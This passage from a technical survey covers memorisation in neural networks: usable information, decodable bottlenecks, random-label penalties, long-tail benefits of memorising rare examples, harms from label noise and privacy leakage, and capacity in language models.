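A ridge penalty limits how much a readout can use differences between individual training examples. Another way to limit memorisation is to train the features so that the readout cannot use those differences at all. If the readout cannot separate one example of a cat from another, it must give them all the same label, so it cannot fit a wrong label that only one of them has. The representations can still differ, as long as this kind of readout cannot use the differences.

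### Information that a readout can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of what a particular kind of readout can get out of a representation. Let V be a family of readouts, such as all linear ones (this V has nothing to do with the expressed information V(x) used earlier). Each readout f gives every label y a probability f[z](y). The lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach is

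H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[Z](Y),

and, for classification, the *V-information* from the representation Z to the label Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

V-information equals the ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible readout, but it can be much lower for a smaller family. Suppose two features are each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the label is their product. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear readout can do better than guessing, so the V-information for linear readouts is zero. Adding the product as a third feature raises it to 1 bit.

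Computation can therefore create usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is much more useful to a reader after it is decrypted. This distinction also explains how random-label accuracy can rise with depth. Usable information is one definition of how easily a readout can extract a property, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses this definition.

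Researchers can estimate V-information by training a readout on a sample, but the estimate is too high if the family of readouts is very flexible. A linear readout with more features than examples can fit coin-toss labels, so an estimate based on its training loss can be a full bit when the true value is zero. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the estimation error, and this bound grows with the family's Rademacher complexity.

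### Two conditions on the features

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, asked which features are best for someone who will train a readout from a family V on a limited sample. They proposed two conditions:

- *V-sufficiency*: the features have the highest possible V-information about the class label, so some readout in V reaches the lowest achievable loss on new inputs.
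- *V-minimality*: among all V-sufficient features, they have the lowest average V-information about arbitrary labellings within each class. If someone gives every cat a random digit, no readout in V should predict the digits better than their frequencies allow.

An older method, the information bottleneck, instead minimises all the information that features carry about the input. Dubois and colleagues object that this ignores the readout. The method treats a tangled representation as equal to one that a linear readout can separate, if each can be computed from the other. Also, some networks generalise well while keeping all the information in their inputs.

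If the features meet both conditions, the label is a fixed function of the input, and the training set has at least one example of each class, then a theorem guarantees that every readout in V with the lowest possible training loss also has the lowest achievable loss on new inputs. With ordinary features, the loss on new inputs depends on which of the fitting solutions training reaches, but here it is the same for all of them.

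The proof works by contradiction:

1. With fixed labels, the lowest achievable loss is zero, so a best-fitting readout gives every training cat a probability of 1 of being a cat.
2. Suppose it gives some new cats a lower probability.
3. Label the training cats 1 and all other cats 0. This is one of the arbitrary labellings within the class.
4. Adjusting the readout's constants turns it into a predictor of this labelling. It gives the base rate for every cat that the original readout was sure of, and a higher probability of 0 for the rest, all of which are new.
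5. This predictor beats the base rate, so the features have V-information about the labelling. V-minimal features have none.

The assumption about labels excludes label noise. If 10% of labels flip at random, the input no longer determines the label, and no readout can reach zero loss. Dubois and colleagues believe that the theorem holds without the assumption, but they have not proved this. They also point out that in most datasets each input appears once, with one label, so the labels are formally a function of the inputs.

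When labels are wrong, this approach would move the memorisation from the readout to the features. A cat labelled "dog" counts as a member of the dog class, so the two conditions require features that make it indistinguishable from the other members.

### Training against random labels

Nobody can check every labelling of a class, so Dubois and colleagues train the features against a few of them:

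1. An encoder computes the features, and an ordinary readout learns the class labels from them. Both learn from its errors as usual.
2. Each training image gets a number within its class, and the digits of that number become extra labels. In CIFAR-10, cat number 627 gets the labels 0, 6, 2 and 7.
3. Four extra heads, built like the readout, each learn to predict one digit.
4. The encoder learns to raise the extra heads' loss. A weight β sets how much this matters compared with the class labels.

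In the main experiments, Dubois and colleagues trained the extra heads for five steps per encoder step, because otherwise the encoder could win just by changing its features faster than the heads could adapt. They rescaled the features to a fixed mean and variance for the same reason. Four labellings seem to be enough, since using 12 or 20 made little difference.

The extra heads are trained only on the training images, whereas the theorem needs features that hide individual examples among all possible inputs. An encoder might merge the features of the training cats and still scatter those of new cats. Dubois and colleagues bound the estimation error, but their bound for the V-minimality term is β times the logarithm of the number of classes, which is the largest value that term can take. Experiments therefore have to show whether the method works in practice.

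### Deliberately bad readouts

The theorem covers every best-fitting readout, so training a few ordinary ones is a weak test. Dubois and colleagues therefore searched for ones that generalise badly. They froze the features and trained a readout to minimise its training loss minus a tenth of its test loss, so that it would fit the training images but do as badly as possible on the test images. The encoder had three hidden layers and about 21 million weights, and the readout had one hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives the log loss on CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 2.30.

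| Training of the encoder | Ordinary readout | Deliberately bad readout |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Approximate information bottleneck | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Against random labels, heads like the readout | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| The same, heads with 2 hidden units | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| The same, heads with 8,192 hidden units | 1.74 | 1.94 |

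Without regularisation, even the ordinary readout did worse than guessing, because it made wrong predictions with high confidence. On features trained against heads of the right size, the worst readout the search found was hardly worse than an ordinary one, much as the theorem predicts. Larger heads should in theory work too, since features that hide individual examples from a larger family of heads also hide them from a smaller one, but larger heads are harder to train against.

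A loss of 1.38 is still poor, since it means the readout typically gave the correct class a probability of about 25%. Dubois and colleagues had left out convolutional layers and other aids to generalisation to isolate the effect of their objective. When they used the objective as a regulariser in an ordinary network trained in a single stage, it did about as well as dropout on MNIST and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 photographs with digits drawn over them. Setting β too high also removed information about the classes.

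### Predicting which networks generalise

Dubois and colleagues also measured V-information about random within-class labels in networks that they had not trained to hide it. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different widths, depths, learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and representation sizes, and kept the 562 that reached a very low training loss. The more V-information a network's features contained about the random labels, the larger its generalisation gap tended to be. The rank correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.47, so the measure ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly.

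The best rival, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights change, had a correlation of 0.39 in the same experiment. It had reached 0.48 in the earlier comparison on which Dubois and colleagues modelled theirs, so the advantage is not secure. They also varied one training setting at a time in a further set of networks covering two datasets and two designs. The correlation was 0.63 when they varied weight decay but only 0.06 when they varied dropout. Dropout evidently affects generalisation in a way that this measure does not detect. These experiments also added no wrong labels, so they provide little evidence about noise.

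### A penalty on random-label accuracy

In 2026, Becker and colleagues turned their random label heads into a similar penalty. The head learns as before, but the features now also learn to make it fail. If p is the probability that the head gives to an image's random label, the penalty on the features is

−λ log(1 − p).

It is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, apparently by mistake, since the formula would then reward memorisation. The random labels here are independent of the classes, whereas Dubois and colleagues number the images within each class.

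A strong enough penalty brought random-label accuracy down to chance on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but its effect on test accuracy depended on the data:

| Training data | Effect of the penalty on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | rises by 1.5 points to 68.5%; reaches 69.2% with ten heads |
| ImageNet with added wrong labels | rises substantially |
| Small subsets of ImageNet | no gain |
| ImageNet-LT, a subset with few images of some classes | network fails to learn classes with under 80 images; mixed effects on others |
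| CIFAR-100 | falls, even with a weak penalty |

Two controls support the result on ImageNet. The penalty brought no gain when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every epoch, so that no head could learn them. They also froze the features of a penalised network and trained a new head on the same random labels. The new head reached 14.65% accuracy, compared with about 70% without the penalty. So the penalty had removed most of the information a head could use to fit the labels, but had hidden some of the rest from the original head.

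When 10% of ImageNet's training labels were wrong, a network trained with the penalty reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and remained accurate on the clean images. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength where both were true. But ordinary regularisers such as weight decay improved test accuracy by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues present the penalty mainly as a tool for studying memorisation, because it can be applied to a chosen layer.

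On CIFAR-100, random-label accuracy fell to chance while training accuracy did not change. A network can therefore fit its training labels without letting the last layer easily distinguish individual images, presumably by grouping images by their labelled class in earlier layers. Features that group a mislabelled image with its wrong class would also give chance accuracy on random labels.

### Why the penalty helps on some datasets

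Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how densely the training images cover each class. When a class has many images, the features they share are likely to be real features of the class, so a network limited to shared features loses little except the class's errors and oddities. When a class has few images, they may share accidental features, such as a similar background. A network that has to rely on these does worse on new images, which may resemble one training image more than they resemble the accidental pattern.

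The results on the ImageNet subsets fit this account. If memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped most on the small subsets, where random-label accuracy was highest. The architecture does not explain the difference, because a vision transformer also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. The amount of label noise probably does not explain it either, since Northcutt and colleagues found almost the same error rate in ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

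The evidence for density itself is less direct. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and full ImageNet about 1,300, but these counts do not measure how varied the images are. When Becker and colleagues shrank ImageNet, they kept the 100,000 possible random labels, so fewer images shared each label and the penalty changed along with the density. Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 also arises because some test images are near copies of training images, so memorisation helps on the test set. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without these copies.

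### Memorisation moves to other layers

In the ImageNet experiments, the penalty normally acts on the output of the vision transformer's last block. Becker and colleagues trained heads on all 12 blocks and found that the penalty lowered random-label accuracy in blocks 10 to 12 but raised it in blocks 2 to 6. Heads trained on the real classes also became more accurate in the earlier blocks, and on test images the heads on blocks 10 and 11 overtook the one on block 12. They suggest that the penalty leads the network to turn details of single images into class information in earlier blocks, out of the penalty's reach.

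They then applied the penalty to all 12 blocks. This suppressed random-label accuracy at every output but did not improve test accuracy. Additional heads placed inside the blocks still detected some memorisation in the last four. Becker and colleagues think that forbidding image-specific features everywhere is too strict, since early layers may need them to compute something useful.

Penalising block 8 alone gave the most puzzling result. Random-label accuracy dropped to nearly zero at that block and recovered soon after it in the network, yet test accuracy rose about as much as it did with the usual penalty on block 12. Later blocks cannot add information about an image, so the information that later heads used to identify images must still have been present at block 8, in a form that a linear head could not use. The penalty had reduced V-information without removing the underlying information.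 The gain in test accuracy therefore does not seem to require a final representation that hides individual images from the readout.

### Features that never see the labels

In both methods, the encoder sees the class labels while it learns, so it can store wrong labels in the features, which it cannot do if it learns without labels. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) studies methods in which a network first learns features from unlabelled images and a simple readout then learns the labels. One such method, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar features to two augmented versions of an image and different features to different images. Memorisation stays low because only the readout can store label noise and the readout is small, even though SimCLR is not designed to hide individual images.

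To measure this, Bansal and colleagues train the readout once on the original labels and once after replacing each label, with probability η, by a random class. They measure all accuracies against the original labels. Train and Test are the accuracies after training on the original labels. Train(η) is the accuracy on all training images after training on the noisy labels, and NTrain(η) is the accuracy on only those whose label changed. The generalisation gap is then the sum of three differences:

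Train − Test = [Train − Train(η)] + [Train(η) − NTrain(η)] + [NTrain(η) − Test].

They call these the *robustness*, *memorisation* and *rationality* gaps, and count any negative gap as zero, which makes the sum an upper bound. The memorisation gap measures how much worse the readout does on an image because that image had a wrong label. For a network that interpolates with η = 5%, NTrain(η) is zero and the memorisation gap is about 95 points.

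For a readout on features learned without labels, Bansal and colleagues proved that

memorisation gap ≤ (1/η) √(C/2n),

where n is the number of training examples and C measures the complexity of the readout, however complex the features are. C is at most the length of a complete description of the readout, but that version of the bound is far too loose. A linear readout from 2,048 features to ten classes has 20,480 weights. Even at one bit per weight, the bound for 50,000 images and η = 5% is about 750%. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate a much smaller C from repeated noisy runs, based on how closely the readout's departures from the original labels follow the changes made to those labels.

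The table gives some of their results for η = 5%. All values except test accuracy are in percentage points. AMDIM is another method for learning features without labels. The last column gives the limit on the generalisation gap when the theorem's bound replaces the measured memorisation gap.

| Features | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
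| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.75 |
| AMDIM, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0 | 70.52 |
| AMDIM with a ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 14.73 | 1.81 | 16.63 | 0 | 100 |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet | 76.7% | 11.02 | 0.74 | 7.51 | 2.78 | not computed |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet, augmented | 77.2% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 47.90 |

Memorisation is usually the largest part of the gap, but it is far below the 95 points of an interpolating network. On completely random CIFAR-10 labels, such readouts reached only 15% to 25% training accuracy, compared with 100% for networks trained end to end.

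The last row overstates how much augmentation helps a readout with real label errors. Here the readout learned from ten versions of each image, and each version could get its own random label, so an image with one wrong label usually had about nine correct ones. A real labelling error would affect all ten versions.

The bound would fail without the rationality gap. Suppose that an encoder gives every training image excellent features and every other image a vector of zeros. It could do this without labels if it had enough weights to recognise its training images. A small readout on these features would have a low memorisation gap and would fail to fit random labels, yet its predictions on new images would be worthless. The rationality gap would be large, because the readout would assign mislabelled training images to their true class far more often than it would new images. No measurement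 on the training set alone could reveal the problem, and neither could the extra heads that Dubois and colleagues train against.

Measuring the rationality gap requires labelled test data, so the bound does not predict test accuracy from training data alone. Bansal and colleagues instead argue that a sensible method should have a small rationality gap. If a method classifies mislabelled training images more accurately than new ones, one could add each new image to the training set with a random label, retrain, and use the retrained model's prediction. They proved that this would recover the lost accuracy, but it would require a full training run for every prediction.

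A small generalisation gap does not guarantee good predictions either. One set of features had a gap below zero on augmented CIFAR-10 data but a test accuracy of only 67%. The best features learned without labels, however, lose little accuracy compared with supervised training. With a variant of ResNet-152, SimCLRv2 reached 79.8% on ImageNet, against 80.5% for the same architecture trained end to end on the labels.

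## When memorising examples helps and when it harms

When Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation, test accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, so memorising single examples must sometimes help. It can help with rare kinds of input, such as the only penguin in a training set, because their correct labels can look just like errors.

### Subgroups that appear once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as the species within the class "bird". The learner has information about how common subgroups tend to be, but not about how common any particular one is. It cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has trained on an example from that subgroup. In a training set of n examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, fitting its one label improves predictions for that share of new inputs. If it is far rarer, fitting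 the label has almost no benefit. The learner cannot tell these cases apart from a single example.

Feldman's paper includes a small example that can be worked out for n = 1,000. Half of the data comes from 500 uncommon subgroups and half from 500,000 very rare ones. Each subgroup has one of two labels, chosen by coin toss.

| | Uncommon subgroups | Very rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
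| Expected number seen exactly once | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy gained by fitting their labels instead of guessing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

Only about 27% of the 684 subgroups seen once are uncommon, but the learner cannot tell which, so it has to fit all 684 labels to gain the 9.2 points. Its error is then about 34%, the lowest possible here because it must still guess the labels of subgroups it has never seen.

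For any distribution of frequencies, Feldman proved that a learner's error exceeds that of the best possible learner by at least τ₁ for every once-seen label it fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once, and in the small case it is 0.27/n. Feldman also calculated it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on these loses about 7 points of accuracy. If no subgroups have frequencies near 1/n, the loss is negligible, so the argument depends on the long tail.

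The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are flipped, the label of a once-seen subgroup is right with probability 0.9. Fitting it still reduces expected error, by 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) times as much as with clean labels. In the small case, the best learner therefore fits about 68 wrong labels among the 684. When a subgroup has several examples, however, the correct labels can outnumber a wrong one, and fitting the wrong one may do harm, so the argument does not justify fitting every label in a noisy dataset.

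New inputs are almost never identical to training inputs, so fitting an example's label helps only if it also changes predictions for the rest of the example's subgroup. Feldman has to assume that it does, and shows that this holds for linear readouts in high dimensions if different subgroups are sufficiently uncorrelated. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the readout gave the wrong label to a near copy of the input whose label was flipped. If that label had been correct for inputs of that kind, the same private weight would have improved the prediction.

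### The memorisation score

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. To find out, researchers need to know which labels a real network memorises. Feldman's score for example i in a training set S is

mem(i) = P(model trained on S predicts y_i for x_i) − P(model trained on S without example i predicts y_i for x_i),

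with probabilities taken over the randomness of training. In the small case, the best learner always reproduces a once-seen label, and would guess it half of the time without the example, so the score is 0.5. Examples with a companion from the same subgroup score zero. The average over all examples is 0.684 × 0.5, or 0.34, which equals the gap between the learner's training error of zero and its test error of 34%. Feldman shows that the two are equal in general, on average over training sets. A large generalisation gap therefore always means that the model has memorised many labels.

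Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, so about 2,800 had trained on any given image and about 1,200 had not. For ImageNet they trained 2,000.

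About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and about 36% of CIFAR-100's scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32% from ImageNet's training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing as many random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels. But the difference is small, and removing an image takes away everything a network could learn from it, including patterns it shares with other images.

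Feldman and Zhang therefore also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is much better evidence for the long-tail argument, because memorisation helped on a few similar inputs, as we would expect if the argument were right.

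Some of the benefit comes from how the dataset was made. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs had an influence above 40 points, and almost all of those were near-duplicates or photographs from one series. Most memorised images had no strong effect on any test image. At most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised CIFAR-100 images appear in a pair, although a test set of 10,000 images will miss many rare subgroups. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, also distinguishes memorised examples that help with some test input from those that do not.

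Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that takes less compute, training the features once on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only a linear readout on each subset. It found 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. The features had already placed the other images close to their labelled class, so a readout could predict their labels without being trained on them. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' retraining test.

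### Combining rare parts

Memorising a label can improve predictions on more than near copies of the training example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies the minimum-norm solution for inputs with a few active features each, some common and some rare. Suppose a rare feature occurs in only one training example, whose label is 7, and the common features in that example are known to contribute 5. The rare feature must then contribute 2. A readout that fits the label learns this value and can use it in any new combination, including one with another feature that occurs only once in training.

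Noise in a label causes an error of the same size in the rare feature's weight. If label noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on a new input that combines t rare features is roughly tσ². For a common feature, the noise averages out over many examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on networks that receive three images and predict the sum of their values. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from the Omniglot dataset, each with an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared once in training. The test inputs contained two of these ten characters.

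| How the network combines the images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a value for each and adds them | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear readout on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer readout on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay left the training loss at 0.05 or less but made the test loss of the first three networks several times higher. The last network also fitted the training data, but its design prevented it from reusing what it had stored. The test inputs contain the same ten drawings as the training set, so the experiment shows that networks can recall and recombine single examples, but not that they would recognise a new drawing of the same character.

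### What the learner knows in advance

Feldman's learner has to memorise because it knows no rule for the rare subgroups. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) worked out how prior knowledge affects whether memorising helps. They consider linear regression with at least as many features as examples. The labels are Xθ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where X is the feature matrix and the true weights θ come from a known distribution, the prior. The best predictor uses the average of θ given the data. Any predictor with a different training error must predict less well, so whether to memorise depends on how closely the best predictor fits its training labels.

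Two properties of the prior limit the answer. V is the average squared size of the noise-free labels. J, the Fisher information, is large when the prior confines these labels to narrow regions. Cheng and Barber proved that

σ⁴/(V + σ²) ≤ training error of the best predictor ≤ σ⁴/(1/J + σ²).

In the simplest case, each example has its own feature and the prior is Gaussian with variance 1, so V and 1/J both equal 1. The best predictor multiplies each label by 1/(1 + σ²), and its training error is σ²/(1 + σ²) times the noise variance. This fraction is 9% when σ² = 0.1 and 91% when σ² = 10. Cheng and Barber call the σ² = 0.1 case memorisation, although the fit is not perfect.

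In general, fitting the training examples to an error far below the noise level is necessary when σ² is well below 1/J and harmful when σ² is well above V. The paper does not establish what happens between these two ranges. In one example, the best share rises and falls as the noise grows.

Suppose there are two features per example and V is 1. With an uninformative Gaussian prior, 1/J is 0.5, so memorisation is necessary at moderate noise levels. If the learner instead knows that 99% of the signal's variance lies in a particular set of directions, with one direction for every ten examples, 1/J falls to about 0.006. If all of the signal lies in those directions and the noise is small, the predictor that generalises best has a training error of about 90% of the noise variance, and one that fits the training data much more closely generalises worse.

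This is consistent with the results on benign overfitting, because the proven lower bound on the error added by fitting too closely shrinks as features are added. With γ features per example, the bound includes the factor 1/(1 + √γ)², which is about 1/6 when γ = 2 and 1/121 when γ = 100. With infinitely many features per example, the bound disappears, and benign overfitting is possible at any noise level.

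### Small changes near a wrong label

Memorising noise can also do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. An adversary who can alter an input slightly can make the model misclassify it by moving it towards a mislabelled training example that the model has memorised. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that with enough noisy data, every interpolating classifier is vulnerable to this attack.

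Suppose the data lie in 100 equally likely balls of small radius ρ, each containing a single class, and 1% of training labels are flipped. With about 76,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains at least one flipped label. If the classifier memorises these labels, any new input is within 2ρ of a point it gets wrong. This holds even if the classifier is wrong only at the memorised points and has zero test error. The assumption that a few small balls cover the data is demanding, since varied photographs may need an enormous number of balls, or balls so large that a change of 2ρ is no longer small.

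Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect by adding random pixel noise to copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, and flipping some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its test error and error under attack both stayed low. When the noise was strong, each copy was distinct enough for the network to memorise its label. Test error then stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while error under attack rose considerably. Networks trained without wrong labels are also vulnerable to attack.

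*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem and reports that, at the same error rate, mistakes by human labellers harmed robustness less than labels flipped uniformly at random.

### Misleading cues and minority groups

Memorisation can do harm even when every training label is correct. In the ten-input example, suppose the first coordinate is now a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph. It matches the true class for nine inputs and contradicts it for the tenth. Suppose also that a new, weaker feature, equal to +0.3 or −0.3, always matches the true class.

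Without private coordinates, only the weaker feature can fit all ten labels, so the readout must ignore the cue and classifies every new input correctly. With them, the minimum-norm solution is different:

| Input | From the true feature | From the cue | From the private coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input, cue right | 0.273 | 0.528 | 0.198 | 1 |
| Training input, cue wrong | 0.273 | −0.528 | 1.255 | 1 |
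| New input, cue right | 0.273 | 0.528 | 0 | 0.802 |
| New input, cue wrong | 0.273 | −0.528 | 0 | −0.255 |

Positive scores favour the true class. The readout memorises the exception but misclassifies new inputs of the same kind. The squared length of the readout's weights is about 3, compared with 11 for the solution that ignores the cue. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for large datasets in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. If the example-specific features are strong enough and the cue is easy enough to learn, a linear classifier follows the cue on essentially every new input.

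Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same pattern in a readout on real images. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water. They passed the fixed features of a trained network through a random layer of varying width and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. The readout with the lowest error on the worst-classified group, 26.6%, used 90 random features and did not fit all its training data. Readouts large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, though their average error was lower. When whole networks learned to predict hair colour from portraits in the CelebA dataset, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest to over 60% for large ones.

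Without the extra weight, small models also did badly on the worst group. Memorisation let large models fit the heavily weighted exceptions while still relying on the cue, but it did not create that reliance. In simulations, the harm disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues removed the cue or made the groups equal in size.

Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds and found that they were higher in the minority groups. They then proposed a training method that gives an example more weight when models that have not seen it get it wrong. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. Memorisation scores also fell, but because the method reweights examples too, this does not prove that less memorisation caused the gain.

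Feldman and Zhang draw what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that limiting memorisation harms under-represented groups most. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different cases. In Feldman's model, only the stored example predicts a rare subgroup's label. In Waterbirds, the bird itself predicts the label, but a model that memorises the exceptions doesn't need to learn what the bird looks like.

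### Revealing what was in the training data

A memorised label can reveal that an example was in the training set, which matters for data such as medical records. Suppose an attacker knows an example and its label, and there is a 50% chance that the model trained on it. The attacker guesses "yes" if the model predicts the label and "no" otherwise. This guess is right with probability 1/2 + mem(i)/2, so a score of 0.5 gives 75%. The leak occurs even if the stored label affects no other prediction, so even perfectly benign overfitting does not prevent it.

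Differential privacy limits how much a model can leak about any one training example. It requires that adding or removing one example change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If a model trained without an example would predict its label with probability 0.1, then at ε = 1 a model trained with it can predict that label with probability at most 0.27. The memorisation score, which is the difference between these probabilities, therefore cannot exceed 0.17.

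Private training lowers accuracy. In 2017 results that Feldman cites, it reduced the accuracy of the same models from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Private models' errors are mostly on outliers or atypical examples, which is consistent with the long-tail argument. But the randomness that protects single examples can also interfere with learning common patterns, so failing to memorise rare cases may not explain the whole loss.

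### Telling rare labels from wrong ones

Whether to fit a surprising label depends on which is more reliable, the label or the prediction from the rest of the data. Take two classes, and suppose the labeller errs with probability ν and the prediction is right with probability b, independently. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the label is right with probability

(1 − b)(1 − ν) / [(1 − b)(1 − ν) + bν].

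This is above one half exactly when b is less than 1 − ν. For a labeller who errs 10% of the time:

| Accuracy of the prediction without the example | Chance that a surprising label is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 8% |

The first row describes a subgroup seen once, and the last describes a typical image with a flipped label. Many experiments that find harm flip labels at random, so most of the wrong labels fall on typical images. Merullo and colleagues raised a network's accuracy with an edit that removed labels of this kind. Feldman and Zhang used the datasets' original labels and found that keeping the memorised examples helped.

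Sanyal and colleagues compare correct and wrong labels more directly, because they applied one method to both. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it misclassify them, makes single examples harder to fit. It left 997 labels unfitted, 994 of them from the randomised set. It seldom failed to fit a correct label, but it still fitted most of the roughly 8,000 wrong ones.

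On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, mild adversarial training lowered training accuracy from 99.98% to 97.23% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77%. The training images it failed to fit had higher memorisation scores than others in their classes. Sanyal and colleagues also found test images that closely resembled one of these training images and were classified correctly only by the normally trained network. They picked these pairs by hand, and adversarial training changes more than memorisation. Still, the method failed to fit not only wrong labels but also rare correct ones, much as one would expect from Feldman's argument. MNIST has few rare subgroups, so failing to fit them could do little harm to test accuracy there.

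Real labelling errors fall between these cases. They are more common on hard images, where predictions from other examples are also less reliable. If 39% of labels are wrong, roughly as in the earlier check of ImageNet-Hard, then under the two-class formula a surprising label is more likely to be right than the prediction only when the prediction is right less than 61% of the time. For the more careful labeller, that threshold is 90%. Filtering out high-loss examples ignores this difference and can discard the only correct example of a rare subgroup.

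## Memorised errors in language models

A language model also ends in a linear readout, which scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The label is the token that came next in the text. Usually several continuations are possible, so ordinary text contains a lot of label noise even when it has no mistakes. Some of this noise is worth memorising, such as a person's date of birth, which no rule predicts but a user may ask for.

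Another difference is that language models train on most of their pretraining text only a few times, whereas the image networks above often trained on the same wrong label for hundreds of epochs.

### Memory before the readout

Language models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*) trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits to find out which of the two stores memorised sequences. Halfway through training they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and the models forgot the first set. When they restored only the old feed-forward weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance again. The feed-forward weights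 must therefore store at least part of the memory.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports a similar result for LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those on the attention layers stored 2.03.

The readout can still limit what the earlier layers express. On a frozen model with random weights, a larger adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the readout's weights were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust a single number that multiplies all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. A pretrained model with the same adjustment reached 2.96. Pretrained features therefore gave no advantage in storing random text, much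 as a linear head can fit unique random labels on untrained features.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

How much can a whole model memorise? If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a compression program that uses the model can encode the text in −log₂ p(x) bits. Let Q be the distribution from which the text came. The model has then memorised

m(x) = log₂ p(x) − log₂ Q(x)

bits about x, or zero if this is negative. For real text nobody knows Q, so a low code length could come from knowing the language or from having stored the sentence.

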